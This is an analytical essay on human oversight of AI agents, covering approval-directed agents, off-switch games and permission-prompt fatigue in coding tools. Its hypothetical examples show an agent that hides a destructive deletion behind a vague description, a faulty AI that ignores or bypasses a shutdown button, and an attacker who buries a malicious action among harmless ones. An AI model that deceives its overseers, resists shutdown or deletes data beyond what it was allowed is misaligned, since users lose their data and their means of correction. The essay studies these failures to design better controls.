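David Sobel argued in 1994 that such an informed self may not be possible. To compare the lives a person could lead, she would have to know what each is like, and knowing one can make another impossible to grasp. Someone who has lived in a large city, for example, can't also know what it is like to live in a small religious community and be aware of no alternative. If she tried the lives one after another, her view of each would depend on the order. If she forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, the shock would leave little reason to trust her judgement. She might even see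 her actual life the way people see the prospect of living with a severe brain injury, and conclude that it wasn't worth living.

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that information changes the person who receives it. How a life looks to someone depends on her character and concerns, and nobody can have every character at once, so no one can understand all the lives she is supposed to compare from a single point of view. Even if someone could, she might be so different from the original person that it would be unclear why her preferences should count. An account of someone's good has to explain why that good should matter to her, and a better-informed stranger's approval doesn't explain this.

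These objections matter little in the database case. The manager doesn't need to experience several lives to know that she wants her tax records, and reading one more script won't change her character. The objections matter more when an AI helps someone choose a career or a faith, or asks how much of their life they would want to hand over to machines, because reflecting on such questions may create the preference it was supposed to reveal.

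Christiano's worry about very long reflection is a practical form of Rosati's objection. He thought it especially serious for his own attempt at what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *indirect normativity*, which means specifying what is good by describing a way to find out. His attempt relied on a process of reflection that he called "truly outlandish". For approval-directed agents, he settled on "a few hours" of thought instead, as he explains in Arbital's essay.

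This choice gives up the authority that Railton's account would provide. An overseer given a few hours to learn the facts is still the same person, but she isn't fully informed and can still be wrong about her own good. The choice is sensible for most decisions, because the manager would find out about the tax script in a few hours with the right engineer. It doesn't help when learning the facts would take so long that it would change what the manager thinks matters.

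### Today's standards and tomorrow's rating

An agent that aims at approval also has to decide whose approval counts, since its actions can change the overseer. In 2018 Abram Demski distinguished two ways of using a person's judgement. The agent can choose the plan she will rate highest after it has been carried out, or it can judge each plan by her current standards, before the plan has affected her.

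Suppose the agent considers deleting the table, telling the manager that nothing uses it, and filling the gaps in the April report with invented figures. If the plan succeeds, she will rate the result 10 in April. If she considered the whole plan today, including the invented figures, she would rate it −60 or lower. An agent of the first kind prefers this plan to S, and an agent of the second kind rejects it.

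The second agent resembles the one that judges plans by its current utility function and so gains nothing by altering that function. Demski called the temptation to alter the function the easy problem of *wireheading*, or obtaining a reward by interfering with whatever measures it. The hard problem is stopping an agent from manipulating or deceiving the person who evaluates it. He suggested that approval-direction might solve this problem in the same way.

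The method could also give the agent's evaluator some of the information the manager lacks. She sees only what the agent wrote in its proposal, but when the agent evaluates a plan by her standards, it can use everything it knows about the plan, including the line in the tax script and its own intention to hide it. To do this, it must predict how she would respond to these facts. If the developers trained the predictor on her past ratings of one-line descriptions, it may have learned only how she responds to descriptions, and a well-written description of a bad plan would still get a high rating.

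Steven Byrnes argued in 2026 that people already do something similar. Suppose a man takes pride in his honesty because he admires someone who values it. He wants that person's approval, and a successful trick would win it later. But when he considers the trick, he immediately pictures that person's disgust at it, so he usually drops the idea. Byrnes thinks pride feels good because of a built-in reward in the human brain, which he calls Approval Reward, and that something like it might be possible in a brain-like AI.

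He doesn't claim to have a design, and he leaves two problems open. The first is that the evaluator inside the AI has to be a learned model of the person's judgement. People couldn't do this work, because a human being considers several plans a second and a useful AI might need billions or trillions of evaluations. The plans would also be in the AI's internal terms, which people can't read. But the model's judgement will differ from the real person's somewhere. The man in the example has the same problem, because he is moved by his belief about what his hero values, and that belief could be false.

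The second problem is that a faithful copy of the person understands no more than she does. An AI inventing a new technology may consider steps that use concepts no living person has, and the imagined overseer can't judge whether those steps are good ideas. An overseer outside the AI who judges only results may at least see that the invention works. But if the AI applies her standards throughout its reasoning, her ignorance limits every step. This is a stricter form of Christiano's limit of the lesser ability.

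Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, argued that a person can draw on the imagined approval of a historical figure or a cartoon character, but that no feedback will correct this approval if it differs from what is actually good. He was thinking especially of philosophy and long-term strategy, where it is hard to tell good work from bad. He also wondered whether this lack of feedback explains why some of the most able people choose mathematics, where others can check their work.

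Byrnes replied that he was studying how such motives work, not proposing to copy them into an AI. For that purpose, he only needed some people to sometimes act on their self-image even when they are sure nobody will find out. Their behavior shows that a mind can be built to reject deception when nobody is watching, but not that its standards will be right, which is what Dai's objection concerns.

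### Hypothetical approval in developers' rules

Developers already ask their models to imagine what people would say. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to behave and says that Claude should not take high-stakes autonomous actions that its principals "have prohibited or would prohibit if asked". The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, tells them to consider people's "plausible implicit goals and preferences" when interpreting an instruction.

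In both cases the model does the imagining, usually during a task and without anyone checking the result. Neither document provides a separate predictor of human ratings like the one in Christiano's design. The model relies on what it learned about people in training and any information about these particular people in the conversation.

The two rules use the imagined answer differently. Anthropic's rule treats an imagined refusal as a veto, even on an action that nobody has expressly forbidden. If the model is too ready to imagine a refusal, the company loses some useful work. OpenAI's rule can widen an instruction as well as narrow it, and mistakenly widening one is more dangerous. A model that infers that the manager wants a fast order page above all might take that as a reason to delete the table.

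The words "if asked" also leave open what the imagined person knows. The manager says yes, as she did at the start, if asked whether the agent may remove unused data to speed up the order page, but no if asked whether it may delete a table that the tax report uses. If the model has found that the tax report uses the table, it should imagine asking her the second question. Anthropic's constitution points towards this more informed standard elsewhere, in considering whether people would endorse their reliance on Claude on reflection. But if the model hasn't found the tax script either, the imagined manager doesn't know about it, and her imagined approval is no better informed than her real approval.

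Developers can supply some of the feedback that Dai found missing by taking a random sample of the model's decisions, giving the real person the facts and an afternoon to think, and comparing her answers with the ones the model predicted. If the model is wrong in one case in 100, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. If it is wrong in one case in 10,000, the chance is only about 3%, and a rare error may still do serious harm, such as deleting the records.

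## The value of asking before acting

An agent can wrongly predict whether its overseer would approve of an action, and it can often avoid the mistake by asking her. The database agent could check with the manager before it deletes the table. But the question interrupts her, and if she knows less about the table than the agent does, her answer may make the decision worse.

### Act, stop or ask

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied an AI that wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The AI can take an action without asking her, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also tell her what it intends and wait for her to allow the action or switch the AI off. The AI and the person get the same payoff, and she knows what the action is worth to her.

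Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The average results are:

Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Stopping: 0

Asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

When asked, a person who chooses rationally allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking such a person is never worse than acting or stopping without asking, and is strictly better if the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

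Asking is better than acting only if the person's answer depends on what the action is worth. If she says yes with probability q whatever the AI proposes, asking yields 2q, which is never more than the 2 that acting yields. If she always says yes, asking also yields 2, minus whatever is lost by interrupting her.

Now suppose she errs with probability e in either direction, refusing some good actions and allowing some bad ones. Asking then yields

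0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

When the possible gain and loss are equal, asking helps only if the person errs less often than the AI would. The AI here is wrong 40% of the time when it acts without asking, so e, the person's error rate, must be below 0.4.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting | Asking someone who never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
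| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A confident AI has little reason to consult a fallible person. Sometimes this is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool to show the child an off switch. But if an AI is 99% sure of actions that are good only 60% of the time, it won't consult a person who errs 5% of the time, and the average result is 2 instead of the 5.5 it would have been if it had asked. Making the AI doubt everything isn't a solution either, because an AI that unsure of what people want can't do much for them.

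Their model of human error is kinder than the manager's situation. They assume that a person allows an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where e is now the mathematical constant and β measures how erratic she is. If β is 5, she wrongly allows a loss of 1 about 45% of the time, a loss of 10 about 12% of the time, and a loss of 60 about six times in a million. A manager who has never heard of the tax script makes mistakes of a different kind. She allows a loss of 60 as readily as a gain of 10, because the two look the same to her.

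### When each side knows something the other does not

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, kept the shared payoff but let each side see only part of the situation. In their File Deletion Game, an AI helps a person delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

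| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she decides knowing only her own version. With version 1.0, the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. With version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she allows it. The average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The pair does better if the AI runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5) / 4, or 1.75. Her answer about code for version 2.0 is always right, but her answer about code for version 1.0 would always be wrong, because she would refuse the code on the computer where it works and allow it on the one where it doesn't. An AI that fully shares her aims therefore sometimes does better by not asking, even though she is perfectly rational and knows something it doesn't.

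Garber and colleagues also show that the AI can always defer to the person without loss if she has all the relevant information it has, and that it never needs to defer if it has all the relevant information she has. Neither result requires the person or the AI to know everything.

Giving either side better information, or letting them exchange more messages, never lowers the payoff from their best joint strategy. If the AI in the File Deletion Game can tell the person which version its code is for, she decides correctly every time. The average payoff rises to 2, and the AI can ask every time. A permission request that includes what the AI has found out can therefore be worth more than a bare request or no request.

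Giving the person only some of the missing information can make the AI ask less, though. In a variant of the game with three versions, the AI always asks if the person sees only the first digit of her version number, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the AI stops asking about one of its two kinds of code, and the average rises to 4/3. She can now block the one very harmful combination, so running the other kind of code without asking is worth the occasional loss. Messages from the AI can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which an AI that can't communicate always asks, one with a limited vocabulary almost never asks, and one that can report everything it sees can again always ask.

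These results assume that the person considers what she can infer from the AI's decision to ask. If she doesn't, giving her more information can make the outcome worse, and an AI could then have a reason to keep her less informed.

### When the AI's aims may be wrong

All of this assumes the AI is trying to do what is best for the person. Getting an AI to do so is a difficult open problem, according to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025). In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adds that even an AI that is uncertain about people's preferences might not defer to them, because it might not value learning or might doubt that it would learn what they actually prefer.

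*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error makes an AI ignore a person's orders. The AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that an error has reversed a sign in its reward function, so that it counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because it calculates that the action is always worth at least 2. In 5% of cases, the AI is faulty and the risky action is worth −50, which takes 2.5 off the average. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

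Carey then adds a shutdown button that the person can press after the AI has chosen the risky action but before any harm occurs. If the AI decides for itself whether to obey the button, the button doesn't help, because the faulty AI ignores it. If the designers hard-code the AI to shut down, the person can order the safe action and press the button if the AI disobeys. She then gets 1 from a working AI and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. This fails if the faulty AI can bypass the button. Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant to work when every other assurance has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the AI's beliefs and values being right.

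*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) applies similar reasoning to everyday orders. It compares an AI that follows each order literally with one that infers what the person wants and acts on that. If the person sometimes gives poor orders and the inferring AI's model of her is right, it does better than the literal one. If its model leaves out something she cares about, it disobeys too often and can do worse. For example, an agent whose model of the company leaves out tax records would treat the manager's refusal to delete the table as a mistake. Milli and colleagues recommend that AI systems "err on the side of obedience" for now.

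### Refusing by default

A veto can prevent harm even if the person who holds it knows very little. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes an agent trained to cross a grid by an efficient route. After the training, the researchers added lava to that route. At each step the agent either acts or asks, while a simulated overseer either trusts it or steps in. The overseer doesn't know where the agent is going, and when it steps in, it picks at random among the moves that don't enter the lava. The agent learned to ask near the lava, the overseer learned to step in there, and the agent reached its goal without touching the lava.

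The overseer in the grid could recognise lava, but the manager sees nothing dangerous about the table. Her veto can protect the company only if she refuses because she can't tell whether the deletion is safe. The overseer also had no power over an agent that didn't ask.

Refusing what she doesn't understand costs the company the good actions among them. Suppose the manager can't judge a proposal at all. If the agent's aims are right, such proposals are worth 2 on average. If its aims are wrong, they lose L. Refusing yields 0. Approving yields

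2 × (1 − w) − L × w

where w is the chance that the agent's aims are wrong. Refusing is better when w is greater than 2 / (2 + L).

| Loss if the agent's aims are wrong | Average result of approving when w is 1% | Value of w above which refusing is better |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.88 | 16.7% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | −8.02 | 0.2% |

When the possible loss is small, approving by default is better unless the agent is quite likely to be faulty. The company would lose 2,000 by refusing a thousand harmless proposals from a sound agent. When the possible loss is very large, even a slight doubt about the agent justifies refusing. A company could therefore, by default, approve changes to a test copy and refuse deletions from the live database.

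Refusing is also safe only if doing nothing is safe. If an agent proposes to fix a security hole that attackers are already using, a refusal may do more harm than a mistaken approval.

The harder condition is that the manager has to notice when she doesn't understand. "Removing unused data" seemed clear to her, so refusing whatever confused her wouldn't have stopped the deletion. Under a stricter rule, she would refuse every deletion until someone other than the agent had listed what reads the table. Her approval would then depend on evidence rather than on her feeling that she understood.

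An AI that is free to choose has little reason to cooperate with such a policy. If the person refuses everything, asking yields 0 in the original example and acting yields 2, so even an AI that shares her aims does better by not asking. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that together guarantee an AI of this kind will shut down whenever a vigilant person would want it to. One condition is that she never requests a shutdown when continuing would be better, and refusal by default violates it. The company therefore can't rely on the agent's judgement to enforce the policy. It could instead give the agent a database account that can't delete anything without the manager's approval.

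### Which actions are worth a question

The off-switch game gives a general formula for the value of asking. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let a person make mistakes about good actions and bad actions at different rates. If the AI would otherwise act, their result means that asking gains

(chance of a bad action) × (loss) × (share of bad actions she stops)

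and costs

(chance of a good action) × (gain) × (share of good actions she refuses)

plus whatever it costs to interrupt her.

In the database case, the agent will delete the table (plan P) unless the manager refuses, in which case it adds memory to the server (plan S), which is worth 2. Compared with S, the deletion gains 8 if nothing uses the table and loses 62 if the tax report does, which happens one time in ten. Before the cost of the interruption, asking is worth:

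| The manager | Bad deletions she stops | Good deletions she refuses | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows everything relevant | 100% | 0% | 6.2 |
| Knows part of it | 50% | 5% | 2.7 |
| Knows nothing and says yes | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Knows nothing and says no | 100% | 100% | −1.0 |

The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. A 1% chance of losing 620 adds as much to the value of asking as a 10% chance of losing 62.

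A loss is smaller if someone can undo it. Suppose the agent archives the table instead of deleting it. The page gets just as fast, and if the table turns out to be needed for the tax report, someone restores it in April and the company ends up 3 worse off in total. Archiving without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 3, or 8.7 on average. Deleting after asking the partly informed manager is worth only about 5.7, even without counting her time. Asking her about the archiving would make things slightly worse, because the company would lose more from the good proposals she refused than it would save from the bad ones she stopped. So before the agent asks about an irreversible action, it should look for a reversible one that does the same job. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes building a related preference into the AI, as a penalty on any first move that permanently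 removes future options.

The agent can be wrong about whether an action is reversible. If the company deletes archives after 90 days, a table archived in October will be gone well before the report runs in April. Unless the agent has confirmed that it can restore the table and that the archive will last until then, it should treat archiving as deletion.

The formula also relies on the agent's own estimates of gains and losses, which will be wrong if the agent has the wrong aims. The developer or the company should decide in advance that the agent must ask before any action that could do severe and permanent harm, whatever it calculates. Christiano similarly suggests that Arthur sometimes consult Hugh in person, even when it knows what he wants.

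### Asking about wishes and asking about consequences

The value of a question also depends on whether the person knows something about the decision that the AI doesn't. Wängberg and colleagues point out that a person knows her own utility by definition, even though an AI may process data faster and reason better than she does. This is a reason to ask her what she wants even if she is a poor judge of what will happen.

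Suppose the agent knows that a deletion would speed up the order page and erase all customer orders more than five years old, but doesn't know whether the company still wants those orders. It estimates a 60% chance that the deletion is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The manager knows what the company wants and gives the wrong answer only 5% of the time. Asking her and deleting only if she approves has an expected value of 5.5, compared with 2 for deleting without asking.

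Now suppose the company doesn't want the old orders, and the only doubt is whether some other program uses the table. The agent has searched every script and concluded that none does, with a 2% chance of being wrong. The manager would answer from memory, with a 30% chance of being wrong. With the same stakes, acting on the search yields 9.6 on average, and following her answer yields 6.8.

The agent can still ask her for information without leaving the decision to her. If she remembers that an accountant keeps a spreadsheet linked to the database, the agent can check it. People often know such local facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that even an AI that knows exactly what a person values can make a disastrous choice if it lacks a key fact she has. It can therefore be useful to ask her "Who else might use this table?" even when there is little point in asking "Is it safe to delete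 this table?"

The agent can sometimes learn what she wants without interrupting her, for example by reading a written company policy on how long to keep orders. But the proof that an AI benefits from leaving its off switch alone assumes that her decision is its only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if an AI has other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this as a weakness of the result, separate from irrational people and overconfident AI.

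Many ordinary mistakes happen because the user left out something only she knows, such as which guests should have access to a smart lock. She can answer that question without understanding how the lock works. Overman and Bayati also tested their method on simulated tasks with vague instructions, where an agent might give the wrong guests access or make a trade without confirming the details. They trained two 30-billion-parameter language models, one as the agent and one as the overseer. The models learned to concentrate their questions and interventions on the risky steps, and safety violations fell.

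Asking people what they want helps only if the agent describes the consequences accurately. Suppose an agent plans to delete a database table to make a page load faster, but a script uses that table to produce the April tax report. The agent could tell the manager that the report would be incomplete without the table, then ask whether she still wants the faster page. She can answer that without reading any code. But if the agent has the wrong aims or missed the script, its description may be false, and she may approve the deletion without knowing what it will do. To catch this, the company has to check the description independently.

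## What a user's permission is worth in practice

A manager who gets one permission request a week has time to check whether its description is true. Users of coding agents may get dozens or hundreds a day, most of them about harmless actions. Approving without reading rarely causes a problem they notice, so a yes may show only that the user wanted the agent to carry on.

### What triggers a request and what a yes allows

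In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that could change something. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on what a program can reach, and asks when it needs to go beyond them. The documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI gives roughly these rules:

| What the agent wants to do | Claude Code in Manual mode | Codex in its Auto preset |
|---|---|---|
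| Read a file in the project | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Edit a file in the project | Asks | Goes ahead |
| Run a command that changes only the project | Asks, unless a saved rule allows it | Goes ahead |
| Run a command that uses the network | Asks, unless a saved rule allows it | Asks |

Codex also asks before using a connected app's tool if the tool is labelled destructive. This works only if the tool's developer labelled it correctly. OpenAI explains that when Codex operates other programs through the screen, the user still approves each app, even if a reviewer agent handles the other requests.

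When a user chooses "don't ask again" in Claude Code, the choice saves a lasting rule for a shell command but covers file edits only until the session ends. Claude Code offers this option only when the prompt can show everything it would allow.

A saved rule covers the text of a command, not its effects. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that allows a project's tests to run, though what those tests do depends on files the agent may have edited since the user saved the rule. Anthropic also warns that a rule for a tool that launches other programs covers whatever the tool launches, including a command that deletes the whole folder. A manager who is tired of approving database queries might allow every command that begins with the database program's name, which would let the agent delete tables as well as read them.

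### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Anthropic doesn't say whether the two figures cover comparable users, so the increase may not mean that people became less careful.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, though a user may reject a plan because she prefers another design rather than because she has found a danger.

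As people gain experience, they manually approve fewer of an agent's actions. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many seem to stop approving each step and instead watch for signs of trouble. That lets them interrupt an agent that spends ten minutes on the wrong problem, but they can't react in time to stop a deletion that takes a second.

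The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), includes Anthropic's caveat that manual approval is the default setting. Some of the change may therefore come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave after ten.

By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

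These figures don't measure how well people judge the requests they do see. If 1% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. An approval rate of 97% could come from someone who reads everything and is slightly too cautious, or from someone who reads nothing and refuses 3% at random.

### How much a yes reveals

Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful, and that a user approves 95% of the harmless ones and 90% of the harmful ones. Out of 10,000 requests, she approves 9,405 of the 9,900 harmless ones and 90 of the 100 harmful ones. The chance that an approved action is harmful is

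90 / (9,405 + 90) = 0.95%

Before she answered, it was 1%. Her yes therefore says almost nothing about whether the action is safe. What matters is the difference between her two approval rates, which the overall rate conceals:

| User | Harmless requests approved | Harmful requests approved | Overall approval rate | Chance of harm after a yes | Chance of harm after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
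| Ignores the content | 95% | 95% | 95.00% | 1.00% | 1.0% |
| Notices a little | 95% | 90% | 94.95% | 0.95% | 2.0% |
| Notices most harm | 95% | 10% | 94.15% | 0.11% | 15.4% |

The last user stops nine times as many harmful actions as the second, but their overall approval rates differ by less than one percentage point, so a developer who logs only their answers could hardly tell the two users apart.

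Testing whether users catch harmful requests requires knowing which requests are harmful. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and nothing dangerous could run.

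If ordinary users also approved 86.4% of harmful requests, and 97% of requests overall, a user's approval would lower the chance that a request is harmful only from 1% to 0.89%. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two different groups. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real users might take more care. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, and it published the results to support a change to its product. But the commands in the test were clearly dangerous, and a deletion described as removing unused data would probably be harder to catch.

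The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Fatigue may explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

### Attention as a limited supply

An unnecessary permission request can do harm if it uses up attention needed for a later one. Turan (2026) models this effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. He collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them hard to classify, and labelled each as safe, as needing approval or as something to block.

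Turan then had language models label the same actions while playing three kinds of reviewer: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Turan uses the models as stand-ins for people, so the figure doesn't show how much human reviewers disagree. The results suggest that a refusal may reflect a low tolerance for risk rather than a better understanding of the action.

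In the fatigue model, a reviewer who has already answered ℓ requests catches a dangerous one with probability

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here C is the number of requests she can handle before she tires. If C is 25, she catches everything up to that point, half of the dangerous requests after 50 and a fifth after 65. A dangerous action gets through if an automatic guard allows it without asking her, or if she approves it when she is tired. Turan varied the share of actions that the guard passed on to her:

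| Requests before she tires | Safest share to pass on | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, asking about every action is less safe than asking about some. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. With C at 25 and a guard that asks about 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If the guard asks about 26% of them, the reviewer stays alert until the attacker has sent about 100 harmless actions.

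Turan says that these results follow from the fatigue he assumed, which he didn't measure in people. He also calls the model optimistic because real reviewers make mistakes even when they are fresh. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands near the start of a session, which supports his point. Sending fewer requests to reviewers like these would help much less than it does in the model. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline that Anthropic observed, removing it would only bring the testers back to catching about 17% of dangerous commands.

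### Whether overseeing weakens the overseer

Fatigue within one session passes with rest. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who supervise AI over a long period also gradually lose the skills that supervision requires, because they stop practising them. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called a version of this an "irony of automation", observing that the more a machine does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

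Mitchell and colleagues review research on automation which found that operators who no longer take part in a task lose track of what the system is doing. They also review studies of generative AI in which people mistook fluent writing or citations for signs of accuracy, and initial evidence linking writing essays with a language model to weaker connectivity in the brain. The finding closest to permission requests is that experienced developers took a coding agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests.

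That last finding makes the 39% rejection rate for plans less reassuring. A user may examine a plan carefully and then approve the commands that follow with little scrutiny, including one that the plan didn't mention.

Much of this research concerns other tasks, or shows that people oversee poorly without showing that overseeing made them worse at it. To show that months of answering permission requests weaken a person's judgement, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and compare them with people who did the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues plausibly infer this effect from related cases, and they present it as a position they are arguing for.

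More speculatively, they describe a potential feedback loop. A tired overseer approves whatever comes with a confident summary. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains the next version on it. That version writes smoother summaries with fewer awkward details, so overseers look even less closely.

Experiments on RLHF support the middle step of the loop by showing that training on ratings from people who can't check an answer can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Mitchell and colleagues don't report a case of the whole loop occurring with permission requests, and it would also require the developer to train on users' answers to those requests.

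### Who answers for an uninformed yes

Developers tell users to check an agent's work for mistakes, but Mitchell and colleagues say developers give them almost no means to do so. They argue that developers and the organisations that deploy agents should share responsibility for oversight, nearly all of which now falls on users.

Whether approval also transfers the blame depends on what the person could have known. If the agent had told the manager that the tax report uses the table, and she had approved without reading the message, the loss would be largely her fault. But the agent told her it was removing unused data, so what she approved was different from what it did.

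A user might still deserve some blame for approving a change she knew she couldn't assess. If she gets one request a week and has an engineer in the next office, she could easily have asked the engineer. But if she gets 200 a day and her employer judges her on speed, the employer is more to blame than she is.

Under Anthropic's screening rules, a user who asks an agent to "clean up my branches" hasn't authorised it to delete them in bulk, and anything the agent decides for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a vague request doesn't authorise a deletion, then approving a vague description of one shouldn't shift the blame to the user. Anthropic also can't reasonably treat an approval as proof that the user checked the command, because its own study found that people approve 86% of dangerous commands.

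The law comes closest to this question in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Under this article, the overseer must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret that output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system.

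*EU AI Act human oversight*, a commentary on the law, notes that oversight measures must enable the person overseeing a system to stay aware that they may rely on it too much. A warning telling users to double-check everything hardly does that. For certain systems that identify people, the law also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to have all the information the system has about a particular decision. The manager could understand in general how database agents fail and still not know that one script reads this table. The article also doesn't settle who is liable for a mistake, and an ordinary coding agent usually falls outside the high-risk categories.

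The article doesn't yet apply. It was due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this in July. The new date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act is 2 December 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028.

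### Fewer prompts or better understanding

Developers have mostly responded to approval fatigue by asking for approval less often. A sandbox reduces the number of requests without relying on anyone's judgement. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of Codex in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user. With fewer requests, the user has more time for each one but still knows no more about it.

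Automatic screening removes most of the remaining requests. In the same snapshot, a reviewer agent approved 713 of the 720 actions. Of the seven it refused, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes a comparable mode, which the company introduced in March 2026 and made the default for new sessions on several plans in August.

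The screens seem to catch more than hurried people do. Anthropic's blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester study. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so adding their review to the screen would have helped little. OpenAI's reviewer refused about 90% of synthetic cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety checks had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But a model graded those sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

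An earlier version of Anthropic's screen missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screen detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. Anthropic acknowledges that switching to the screen is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

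The screen can also lack the same information as the manager. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files the agent read. This prevents the agent from talking the classifier into approval, but even if the agent had read the tax script, the classifier wouldn't receive the line that matters. It might still block the deletion because deletions are destructive. However, if the manager had told the agent to delete any table the order page doesn't use, the deletion would look authorised.

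Screening can make a permission request more informative if the user is asked only about actions the screen has flagged. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and a screen blocks 89% of these and 0.4% of the rest. These rates are roughly Anthropic's figures from separate tests. The screen then blocks 89 harmful actions and about 40 harmless ones. A user asked about a blocked action would know that it is more likely than not to be harmful, and the request can include the reason it was blocked. The other 11 harmful actions would run without anyone seeing them.

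Limits on irreversible actions reduce the damage a mistaken approval can do, though they don't improve anyone's understanding of the plan. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that a rule forbidding an action applies in every mode, even the one that skips permission prompts. But a rule against one way of writing a command may miss another, and Anthropic recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold. Restricting a database account's rights also avoids this gap, because the restriction applies however the agent writes the command.

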